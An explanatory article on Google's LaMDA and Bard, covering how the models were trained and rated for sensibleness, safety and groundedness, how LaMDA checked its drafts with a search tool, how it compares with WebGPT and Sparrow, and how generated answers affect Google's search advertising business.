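# Google's LaMDA and Bard: how the chat assistant was presented, made more accurate and built into Search

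## What LaMDA and Bard were, and why accuracy mattered to a search company

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, is a family of language models that Google built for conversation. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies. Google showed LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021 and described it in a paper in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Apart from a small demonstration app in 2022, the public could not use LaMDA for almost two years after the conference.

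Google opened its chatbot Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who had signed up. Hsiao and Collins (2023), two Google vice presidents, called Bard "an early experiment" in the launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, and wrote that it ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. Google moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, in May 2023 and to Gemini Pro that December, then renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024. Since then, "Gemini" has referred both to the app that used to be called Bard and to the language models behind the app and the generated answers in Google Search.

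Google developed those answers in Search alongside the chatbot. Hsiao and Collins had already promised to bring language models into Search "in a deeper way", and Google began testing this in May 2023. A year later it released AI Overviews, generated summaries shown above the ordinary results, to users in the United States. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a part of Search where the whole exchange is a conversation with a model, much as in Bard. In July 2026 Google's chief executive described AI Overviews and AI Mode together as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The chatbot kept growing too. In October 2026 Google put the Gemini app at 1 billion users, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

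### How a language model writes a reply

Hsiao and Collins told Bard's first users to think of a language model as a "prediction engine". The program takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's question and whatever it has already written in reply. From that it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every word or piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again with the slightly longer text. For a question *q* and a reply of *n* words, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

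P(w₁, …, wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After this is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the predictions become very good. But nothing in the procedure labels a sentence as true or false. The model learns facts indirectly, from what people write most often. They write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" far more often than anything else, so the likely word there is also the correct one. On obscure matters there is less text to learn from, and the prediction depends more on what sentences of that kind usually look like.

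In an example from Bard's launch post, a user asked for ideas for easy indoor plants, and Bard suggested the ZZ plant but gave its scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name is plausible because the genus is right, the second word looks like Latin, and doubled names are familiar from zoology (*Gorilla gorilla*), although the rules of botanical naming forbid them. Someone who doesn't know the plant can't spot the error from the sentence alone.

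Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "Zamioculcas" the model gives "zamiifolia" a probability of 60% and "zamioculcas" 30%. If the program always chose the most likely word, it would get this name right every time. Hsiao and Collins explained that this makes for dull replies, so in Bard "there's some flexibility factored in". If the program draws words in proportion to their probabilities, it gives the wrong name in about three replies out of ten. But always choosing the most likely word wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, because if the training text had led the model to give the wrong name a probability of 60%, the program would be wrong every time.

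The user never sees the 60 and the 30. Reference works and plant guides state facts without hedging, so a model's reply about plants will most likely do the same, even when its guess is weak. This is why models can give false information "while presenting it confidently", as Hsiao and Collins put it. A model also predicts each word from the text so far, including any wrong words it has produced, so an early mistake can lead to a consistent but false story. A model on its own also has no information about events later than its training text.

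Throughout the history of these products, Google used fine-tuning and retrieval to reduce errors. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen or labelled examples, which makes the kind of reply its makers want more probable. Retrieval fetches text from a search index and gives it to the model before it answers. If the model is given a botanical garden's page on the ZZ plant, "zamiifolia" becomes a much safer guess. But the model can still misread the page or blend it with another, and retrieval can fetch a page that is itself wrong.

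### A list of links and a written answer

Alphabet, Google's parent company, says in its annual report for 2025 that Google Search began as a way to find web pages "organized into ten blue links". Someone searching for whether sprouted potatoes are safe to eat might get pages from a national health service, a university's agriculture department, a cooking blog and a forum. They can see who published each page, open two or three, notice where they disagree, and decide whom to believe. If the blog is wrong, the blogger is responsible for the mistake, and Google is responsible for ranking the page too high.

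With a written answer, the system instead selects which pages to draw on and which to prefer where they conflict, and determines what to leave out and how firmly to state the rest. There may be links beside the text, but the user now needs them only to check the system's conclusion. If the health service warned against eating such potatoes and the blog recommended cutting off the sprouts, a smooth paragraph can hide that they disagreed.

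The difference between search results and a chatbot's answers is one of degree. Google also makes choices when it ranks pages, and most people look no further than the first few results. For years before Bard, it had also placed short extracts from web pages above the list. Those extracts, however, came from identifiable publishers. A generated sentence may not exist on any page, so if it is wrong, there may be no author other than Google to hold responsible.

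Errors also add up differently in a generated answer. If a paragraph makes eight claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the paragraph is error-free only about 85% of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). Alphabet reports trillions of searches a year, and for every trillion that got a generated answer, an error in one answer per thousand would mean a billion wrong answers. Google also presents AI Mode as a place for questions that used to take several searches, so one answer replaces several chances for the user to pick a source.

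A chatbot's mistake can be financially damaging as well as embarrassing for a company whose main product is finding reliable information. The business writer Silverio (2026) recalls in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% in one day in February 2023 after Bard got an answer wrong in a promotional ad.

### Who pays for Search

Search is free for users because advertisers pay for it. Someone who types "running shoes" sees advertisements from shoe sellers alongside the ordinary results, and a seller usually pays Google when the user clicks on its advertisement. Google's income from search therefore depends on the number of paid clicks and the average price per click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), citing Alphabet's quarterly filing, reports that paid clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4% in July to September 2026 compared with a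 year earlier. Together, those increases amount to growth of about 12%. This matches the revenue growth in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which reports that "Google Search and other" brought in $63.35 billion in those three months, up 12%. That category also includes advertisements on Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and it made up just under half of Alphabet's total revenue of $127.58 billion.

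An answer at the top of the page threatens Google's advertising revenue, because users who find what they need there have less reason to scroll through the links and the advertisements among them. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) makes this point using reporting by the *New York Times*. One marketer told the newspaper that his monthly spending on search advertising for a client had fallen from $2,000 to $500 in a year. But if Google had held back from chatbots, its users could have taken their questions to another company's chatbot, where Google sells no advertisements. Alphabet's annual report lists AI developers among its competitors and describes rival products as "literally one click away".

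The same technology also had benefits for Google. People can ask longer and more specific questions of a system that understands ordinary sentences, and they may ask more of them. Huamani reported that Pichai said in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. Google also sells subscriptions that include its most capable Gemini models, which bring in income that does not depend on ad clicks.

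So far, more questions have not brought Google proportionally more money. Growth in search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2026, the figure Pichai gave in July, to 12% in the third. The trade journalist Southern (2026) reports in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that Google named weaker earnings from AI Mode as one reason. Search advertising also dropped below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, mainly because Google's cloud computing revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion. Landymore treats the drop as a grim sign, but that reads too much into the share, since search revenue itself went on rising. The figures fit a business that earns less from a conversation than from a page of links, but they do not yet show a business in decline.

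### True, supported and cited

"Accurate" can mean several things when a system writes its own answers, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. Say that the lighthouse in the town of Port Ellery opened in 1874. The town council's website has the year wrong, as 1847. The harbour office has a web page about mooring fees, with nothing on it about the lighthouse. A chatbot might give any of these replies:

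| Reply | Is it true? | Does it cite a page? | Does that page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1874", with no link | Yes | No | There is no page to check |
| "It opened in 1847", with a link to the council's website | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It opened in 1874", with a link to the page on mooring fees | Yes | Yes | No |

Factual accuracy is whether a statement is true, citation is whether the reader gets a source, and groundedness is whether a source supports the statement. The meaning of groundedness varies. Recent auditors generally compare a statement with the page it cites, while the LaMDA researchers asked whether an authoritative source supported the claim. Their separate measure of "citation accuracy" recorded only whether a reply that needed a source had one, so the link to the mooring fees would have counted in the reply's favour.

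Each reply has a different flaw. Without a link, the reader can't tell the correct date from a lucky guess. The wrong date misleads careful readers most, because those who follow the link to the council's website find the same error there and become more convinced of it. Training a model to stick closely to its sources doesn't fix this problem, which requires a better source. The link to the mooring fees accompanies a correct date, but it makes the date look supported by a page that doesn't support it, and a system that attaches links so loosely will attach them to false dates too.

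Both replies with the year 1874 are accurate, but only the reply with the wrong year matches the page it links to.

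## 2020 to 2022: how LaMDA was trained to give sensible, specific and safe replies

LaMDA grew out of Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Most chatbots at the time handled narrow tasks, and those built for open conversation often contradicted themselves or gave vague replies. Meena's developers wanted a program that could talk about anything, and they needed a way to measure their progress.

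### Meena and the bot that said "I don't know"

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had crowdworkers answer up to two questions about each reply. Does it make sense in the conversation? If so, is it specific to what the other speaker said? "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks just as well. An answer that mentions Roger Federer passes both tests. Sensibleness is the share of replies that pass the first test, specificity is the share that pass both, and the overall score is their average:

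SSA = (sensibleness + specificity) / 2

A chatbot can score well on sensibleness alone by giving vague replies. To show this, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a conversational language model from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its average across sensibleness and specificity was only 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

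Meena scored 72% in free conversation, and 79% after the team improved how the program chose its replies. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%. People talking to each other scored 86%. Of what they said, 97% made sense but only 75% was specific, because people also often say "ok".

Meena's score was closely correlated with perplexity, an automatic measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. Across versions of Meena, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that better prediction alone might be enough to reach a human-level score. Google later tested that idea with LaMDA, which had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena.

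Meena wrote 20 candidate replies to each message and sent the one with the highest probability. Writing 20 candidates instead of one added about ten points to the score. Writing 400 made the replies less sensible, so the most probable reply was not always the best one. The team suggested looking for other ways to rank the candidates. A separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) removed potentially offensive candidates, but the score did not measure safety. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) named safety and bias as the reasons Google was not offering a public demonstration.

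### Adding interestingness and safety

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept Meena's two measures, sensibleness and specificity, and added a third, interestingness, because a better model can do well on the first two and still be dull. In their example, a user asks how to throw a ball, and the reply that you pick it up and then throw it is sensible and specific but not very helpful. A better reply would describe how to hold the ball and swing the arm. Crowdworkers marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to arouse curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. LaMDA's quality score is the average of the three measures.

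A reply can be sensible, specific and interesting but still harmful. When someone asked how to get rid of homeless people, LaMDA without fine-tuning answered "Send them off to war!" That is specific to the question, and some raters might even have found it witty. Thoppilan and colleagues measured safety separately, and LaMDA's replies had to meet a safety threshold before the program compared their quality. If safety had been averaged with the other scores, a cruel reply could still have scored well by being entertaining enough.

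LaMDA's safety rules fall into three groups, covering risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups of people, and misinformation or divisive opinions. They forbid not only slurs and instructions for violence but also medical advice, investment advice and support for a political party. In a blog post also called *LaMDA*, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) described the work on the safety metric as "very early".

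The quality and safety scores don't measure factual accuracy directly. Crowdworkers were instructed to use common sense and mark a reply as not sensible if it seemed factually wrong, but common sense can't settle details such as the year a lighthouse opened. For claims about the world, the researchers used a separate measure, groundedness, and a search system.

### How LaMDA chose a reply

Google first trained the largest LaMDA model, which had 137 billion parameters, on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena was trained on. Half of the text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and documents about programming. This stage, called pre-training, took about 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU-v3 chips, which Google designs for machine learning.

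After fine-tuning, the model could both write replies and rate them. It answered a message in four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give the number as 16 for the pre-trained model, which draws each word from the 40 most probable ones, so that the candidates differ.
2. The same model rates each candidate. The program adds the name of a quality, such as "sensible", after the reply and reads off the probability that the model assigns to a rating of 1. It repeats this for the other qualities and for safety.
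3. The program discards every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold.
4. It ranks the remaining candidates by the formula below and sends the one with the highest score.

Score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Using the same model to write and rate replies saves computing. When the model rates a reply, it has already processed the conversation and the reply, so it only has to process a few more pieces of text for each rating.

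Suppose that a user complains about a neighbour who practises the trumpet at midnight, and that the safety threshold is 0.8. The candidates and all the numbers here are invented:

| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slip a sleeping pill into his tea and you'll both get some rest." | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4.05 |
| "Have you tried talking to him about it?" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 3.40 |
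| "Take up the tuba and offer him duets at noon." | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 3.33 |

The sleeping pill is the most interesting suggestion and would rank first on quality, but the program discards it before the ranking. The user instead gets the suggestion to talk to the neighbour, which narrowly beats the tuba. With equal weights for the three qualities, the tuba would have won by 1.93 to 1.50. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness triple weight because this weighting worked well for all their measures, and in a close ranking like this one it favours the plainer reply.

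The researchers also had LaMDA score 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pre-training text (a turn is one speaker's message) and kept the best 800,000. They then trained the model further on these, which made it more likely to generate good candidate replies.

### Who judged the replies, and how they voted

LaMDA learned from people's judgments how to rate replies. To gather judgments of quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about any topic they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other crowdworkers then judged each reply, and at least three had to answer "yes" for it to count as sensible, specific or interesting. A crowdworker could rate a reply as specific only if they had found it sensible, and as interesting only if they had also found it specific.

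Thoppilan and colleagues give the size of this dataset as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, without explaining the difference. The second figure is almost exactly half the first, so it may include only the model's turns.

To improve safety, participants held 8,000 shorter conversations with a total of 48,000 turns. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the participants tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the safety rules. Three crowdworkers checked each reply. It counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of them saw no violation.

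Under this voting rule, one crowdworker's objection is not enough to make a reply count as unsafe. A reply can even count as safe when all three crowdworkers object to it. If one objects only that it is harmful, another only that it is biased and the third only that it is misinformation, the reply still has two votes in its favour on each point.

About 14% of the replies in this dataset received an unsafe label. Harm was the most common problem, with 5,570 replies, followed by bias with 2,560 and misinformation with 1,260. Some replies belonged to more than one category.

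### What size achieved, and what fine-tuning achieved

Crowdworkers rated each model's new replies to the same two sets of conversations so that the models could be compared. The quality test used 1,477 short conversations from the Meena project. The safety test used 1,458 turns that the researchers had held back from the deliberately provocative conversations, so its results don't show how often LaMDA would be unsafe in ordinary use. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed each test. The fine-tuned models had also learned to use the search system, but this changed the four scores only slightly in the largest model.

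| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 |
| 137 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 |
| 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 |

Thoppilan and colleagues concluded that making the model larger improved quality but, alone, did little for safety. They had expected this, because pre-training teaches a model to imitate text that contains both safe and unsafe examples, and a larger model imitates both better.

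Their explanation is plausible, but the scores show less of a contrast than their conclusion suggests. The largest pre-trained model, almost 70 times the size of the smallest, scored 3.2 points higher on safety and 3.6 points higher on sensibleness. With roughly 1,500 replies in each test, chance alone can shift a score by a point or two. Interestingness rose more, but from a very low start, and none of the four measures improved a great deal.

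The results also suggest that better prediction alone would not have been enough. The largest pre-trained LaMDA averaged 65% on sensibleness and specificity, while Meena, a far smaller model, had scored about 72% on the same set of conversations before its final improvements. The comparison is rough because different crowdworkers did the rating and Meena had learned only from conversations, but it gives no sign that LaMDA's greater size made its replies more sensible or specific. After fine-tuning, LaMDA's average was almost 86%.

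Fine-tuning made much more difference than model size. The small fine-tuned model beat the large pre-trained one on all four measures. In the largest model, fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 4.8%. The human-labelled data it used was less than 0.001% the size of the pre-training data, which would be under 16 million words. Fine-tuning the largest model took 64 chips for 36 hours, about one six-hundredth of the chip time used for pre-training.

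These gains reflect both further training and the filtering and ranking of replies. The pre-trained model also generated 16 candidates, but the program chose among them by probability and length, without a safety check. The safety score of 95.2% therefore applies to the replies LaMDA sent to users, and the model may still have generated unsafe candidates that the filter removed.

### The limits of the scores

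Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that using a single safety score was a key limitation. It counts a crude joke the same as instructions for an assault, and it can rise while one kind of problem gets worse if others improve enough. It also hides conflicts between the rules and what a user needs. In one of their examples, a user feels depressed and asks what to do. The pre-trained model suggested a walk, then a call to a friend, and a psychiatrist if nothing else worked. The fine-tuned model recommended watching stand-up comedy, after which "you will forget about it". The second reply stays further from medical advice, which the rules restrict, but it is worse for someone who is ill. Neither this example nor the combined score shows how often this happened.

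The researchers also wrote the rules for US society, and all the participants lived in the United States. In the group that held the safety conversations, 56% of those who reported their age were between 25 and 34, and none were over 64. A majority vote settled every label, but the researchers did not study how crowdworkers disagreed. A later project, *DICES Dataset* (2023), took nearly the opposite approach, with over 2.5 million safety ratings of just 1,340 conversations. The raters came from two locales, and their ethnicity, age and gender were on record. Researchers can use the dataset to see which groups disagree about what is safe, but it too left open how a developer should act on such disagreements.

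LaMDA beat people on interestingness, but the crowdworkers it was compared with were a weak baseline. They wrote replies for a test, with little training and no extra pay for good writing. Thoppilan and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to be very interesting under those conditions. LaMDA was still well behind the crowdworkers on safety, where they mainly had to avoid saying anything terrible.

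Rare failures are the most serious gap in this testing for a product with many users. Most participants who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems and missed unusual ones. The safety test came from the same collection of conversations, so it probably missed them too. It was also too small to catch rare events reliably. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 1,458 answers has only about a 14% chance of containing one (1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 0.14).

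When Adiwardana and colleagues introduced the quality test, they noted that its conversations are mostly small talk about hobbies, opinions and feelings, and that it leaves out factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. LaMDA's 92.3% for sensibleness is therefore weak evidence of how well it would answer the questions people type into a search engine.

### From rating replies to training on preferences

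Developers now use human judgments to change what the model writes, and rely less on choosing among finished replies. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains using OpenAI's InstructGPT. People pick the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the trumpet example, the aim would be for the model to stop suggesting the sleeping pill, leaving less for a filter to catch.

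Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of that model's training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of Gemini models, describes safety training that takes rewards from both a reward model trained on human preferences and a "critic", a language model instructed to grade replies against written criteria. Google can change those criteria by editing the text, whereas a new safety rule for LaMDA would have required people to relabel thousands of replies.

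## 2022: how LaMDA checked its replies against a search system

Thoppilan and colleagues connected LaMDA to a search system and trained it to check its drafts before replying, because fine-tuning for quality and safety had not given it a way to look anything up. A larger model can memorise more facts, but some facts change, such as Rafael Nadal's age or the time in California, and no training text covers everything users might ask about.

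### Groundedness, informativeness and citation accuracy

To see whether this worked, they needed to measure how often LaMDA's claims had support. Suppose that a model writes *N* replies in a test. Of these, *C* make claims about the outside world, and authoritative sources support the claims in *S* of them. Two of the measures share a numerator but divide it by different totals:

Groundedness = S / C

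Informativeness = S / N

Citation accuracy is the share of replies making claims about the world that also give a source's web address. It excludes well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs, because they don't need a citation.

If 60 of 100 replies make claims about the world and 44 of those 60 are supported, groundedness is 44/60, or 73%, and informativeness is 44/100, or 44%. The other 40 replies, remarks like "That's a great idea", lower informativeness but don't affect groundedness.

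A model can therefore raise its groundedness by making fewer claims. If it stated facts in only the 30 easiest of the 100 replies, and 27 of these had support, its groundedness would rise to 90%. But users would get 17 fewer supported replies than before, which would show up as a fall in informativeness from 44% to 27%.

LaMDA often improvised a personality, and the researchers saw no need for a source when it said something like "I baked three cakes last week". They did require one for historical facts, such as Julius Caesar's date of birth.

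Three crowdworkers scored each reply, and the majority decided the result. On a form, they marked whether the reply contained any factual claims and, if so, whether it was correct. They had to look up every claim with a search tool. A reply failed if any claim went against the general consensus in the search results or if any link didn't open.

In practice, the groundedness score recorded whether a reply agreed with what crowdworkers found when they searched, although the definition of groundedness refers to authoritative sources. If they had looked up the Port Ellery lighthouse and found only the town council's page, they would have marked a reply with that page's wrong year as grounded.

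### From a draft to a checked reply

LaMDA's toolset consisted of a calculator, a translator and a search system. The toolset took a line of text, tried it on all three and returned a list of their results. For "135+7721" the calculator returned "7856", and for "hello in French" the translator returned "Bonjour". A tool that couldn't interpret the text returned nothing. The search system could return a fact, such as Nadal's age, or short extracts from web pages with the pages' addresses.

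Thoppilan and colleagues use Nadal's age to show how a reply took shape:

1. The model drafts a reply from what it learned in training: "He is 31 years old right now."
2. It reads the conversation and the draft, and writes a query for the toolset: "Rafael Nadal's age".
3. The toolset returns the number 35.
4. The model reads all of this and either writes another query or corrects the draft and replies to the user: "He is 35 years old right now."

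The same model drafted and checked replies, with separate training examples for each task. No hand-written rules determined when it searched or what it searched for. The first word of its output named the recipient, either the toolset or the user, and the program sent the text there. This repeated until the model addressed the user. Because a model might keep searching forever, the researchers limited the number of queries, to four in their main example.

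In that example, a researcher asked LaMDA for its opinion of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The draft reply praised her later work and listed her among the artists who had inspired Joan Miró. The dates don't fit, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

The model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and received an extract from an Australian gallery's website about how late in life Gascoigne had begun her career. It sent the same query again and received the next-ranked extract, from the same page, which mentioned that she had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The model then replied to the user, having used two of its four permitted queries. The reply was as enthusiastic as the draft, but it left out Miró, mentioned the flower arranging instead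 and linked to the gallery's page.

The model dropped the claim about Miró because the search had produced no evidence for it, although neither extract contradicted it. This policy is sensible for a system prone to inventing things, but it also removes true claims when evidence for them is hard to find. Users didn't normally see the draft or the queries, so they couldn't tell that LaMDA had removed anything.

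Many retrieval systems search first and then write. Thoppilan and colleagues instead had LaMDA write a draft and then revise it, because this let them add search without losing the gains in quality and safety from earlier fine-tuning. The drawback is that the draft shapes the search. LaMDA searched for Gascoigne together with Miró only because its draft had made up a connection between them. If the second extract hadn't contained an interesting fact about Gascoigne, the model would have had little to replace the invented connection with.

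### How crowdworkers taught LaMDA to do research

The researchers noticed that people also made well-supported claims more often when they could use the toolset. Most people don't know Nadal's age, for example, but they can look it up. The researchers therefore recorded people using the toolset and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

Crowdworkers had rated LaMDA's replies for quality and safety. For fact-checking, they corrected the replies, in 4,000 dialogues totalling 40,000 turns. Some crowdworkers talked to LaMDA and steered the conversation towards factual questions, while others reviewed records of earlier conversations. They approved a statement straight away if it made no claim that might need a source, concerned only LaMDA's improvised personality, or was common sense, and they researched all other statements.

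Crowdworkers used the same toolset as LaMDA, which took in and returned plain text. They typed queries, read the results and rewrote the reply so that its claims had good sources, adding links if they had used material from the open web. The model could learn from these records which queries a person would write for a given draft and how they would revise it after seeing the results. A person's age in the records would soon be out of date, but the model could keep using the method. In another 1,000 dialogues, with 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled the model's own queries and corrections as right or wrong, which helped it rank its options.

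### How much the search system helped

The researchers tested groundedness on 784 turns from an existing collection of conversations on many topics. Cheng and Thoppilan note that the test was meant to be especially difficult. The table shows the percentages for the largest model at three stages of training. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made claims, and subtracting informativeness from that share gives the share with unsupported claims.

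| Stage of training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 57.9 | 41.3 | 71 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety | 67.9 | 50.5 | 74 | 24 |
| Fine-tuned to use search as well | 73.2 | 62.3 | 85 | 23 |

LaMDA's groundedness improved even though it made factual claims more often. It stated facts in about 85% of its replies, up from 71% before any fine-tuning, and a larger share of those replies had support.

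About two-thirds of the gain in groundedness came before LaMDA learned to search, probably because crowdworkers had already marked down factual errors they recognised when rating sensibleness. Adding search then led LaMDA to state more supported facts, which raised informativeness by almost 12 points. It hardly changed how often LaMDA made unsupported claims, which went from 24 to 23 in every 100 replies, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of this size.

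Model size also mattered more for groundedness than for quality and safety. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, reached only 53% groundedness after all its fine-tuning, less than the largest model achieved without any fine-tuning. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room to memorise uncommon facts. It may also take a capable model to write a good search query and make sense of the results.

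LaMDA's citation accuracy was 65%, so about a third of the replies that needed a link had none. Its replies were more informative than those of crowdworkers who had to answer from memory. Even with its search system, though, LaMDA was still far behind crowdworkers who could use search tools, on both informativeness and groundedness.

### Mount Everest and the music adviser

The researchers also tried LaMDA in two roles that a product might need. In one, it spoke as Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. Neither role required further training. For Everest, the researchers started the conversation with the greeting "Hi, I'm Mount Everest" and an invitation to ask questions. For music, they supplied a few sample exchanges.

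Crowdworkers talked to both characters, as played by LaMDA and by the pre-trained model, for a total of 600 turns. Others judged whether each reply fitted the role and whether it was helpful, meaning correct and useful. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Role | Model | In role | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | Pre-trained only | 85 | 18 |
| Mount Everest | LaMDA | 91 | 65 |
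| Music adviser | Pre-trained only | 84 | 31 |
| Music adviser | LaMDA | 89 | 57 |

Even without fine-tuning, the model stayed in character most of the time, but its replies were often useless. When a user asked the pre-trained model, playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of that information. The fine-tuned version, LaMDA, gave the height as over 29,000 feet. It also told a user that Edmund Hillary was 33 when he reached the summit in 1953, and linked to his Wikipedia page.

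Cheng and Thoppilan presented part of an Everest conversation as "educational and factually correct", but said they had picked a good one. In the full test, about 30% of LaMDA's replies as Everest contained facts that could not be traced to a known source, which is a poor result for one of the best-documented mountains in the world. That figure includes any small talk, so the rate was probably higher among replies that stated facts.

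The music adviser had more practical problems. About 9% of its replies failed to recommend any music, and about 7% contained a broken link.

### WebGPT and Sparrow

Other laboratories were also connecting language models to search engines. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and it wrote its answer after collecting the quotations. The team trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a model trained on people's choices picked one. People preferred this version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

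DeepMind, an AI laboratory also owned by Alphabet, published a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. It built on the laboratory's GopherCite system. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) says that GopherCite backs its answers with word-for-word quotations and can decline to answer when its confidence is low. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had Sparrow write eight replies to each message, four without search results and four using extracts found through Google Search. A scoring model then chose among the replies. Unlike LaMDA's developers, Sparrow's developers also used reinforcement learning from human feedback.

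When Sparrow answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. This can't be compared directly with LaMDA's 73.2%, because Sparrow's raters judged each answer against a single extract shown beside it, while LaMDA's crowdworkers could search wherever they liked and also scored replies that came without a source. Because a supported answer is not necessarily correct, Sparrow's developers also fact-checked 100 conversations themselves and judged about 80% of the answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone who tried could easily make Sparrow give a wrong answer.

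### What a source can and cannot fix

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that grounding lets users or other systems judge a reply by how reliable its source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it. They did not claim that grounding makes a reply true. In the Gascoigne example, a reader can open the gallery's page and find the passage about flower arranging, whereas the claim about Miró came without a link.

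The search system also let LaMDA give up-to-date answers without being retrained. When a user asked for the price of Ford shares, LaMDA gave $14.24, which was correct at the time.

Sources also help developers. As Nakano and colleagues point out, checking whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than establishing whether the claim is true. Raters also agree more often when they check for support, so a model learns more from the same amount of rating work.

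But this kind of check doesn't test whether the source itself is reliable. WebGPT's developers gave an example to show that it sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". *DREAM* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI research reports, describes an experiment on this problem. The researchers started with 15 true claims, each with a supporting citation, and gradually replaced them with plausible false claims whose citations supported them just as well. A score that only compared claims with their citations stayed the same, even when every claim was false.

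Unreliable sources are still a problem for chatbots that search the web. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked four such chatbots, none made by Google, about 100 claims on subjects that attract misinformation. About 1% to 2% of the sources with a credibility rating were unreliable. But a conversation can cite many sources, and with two OpenAI models, about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site.

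A model can also misstate good sources, and this problem needs a different remedy. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT mostly erred in paraphrasing or combining what it had read, and seldom made wild inventions. Thoppilan and colleagues likewise acknowledged that LaMDA could misstate what an authoritative source contained. The problem still occurs in AI Overviews, which a Gemini model writes from retrieved pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, and that this had little to do with how credible the pages were.

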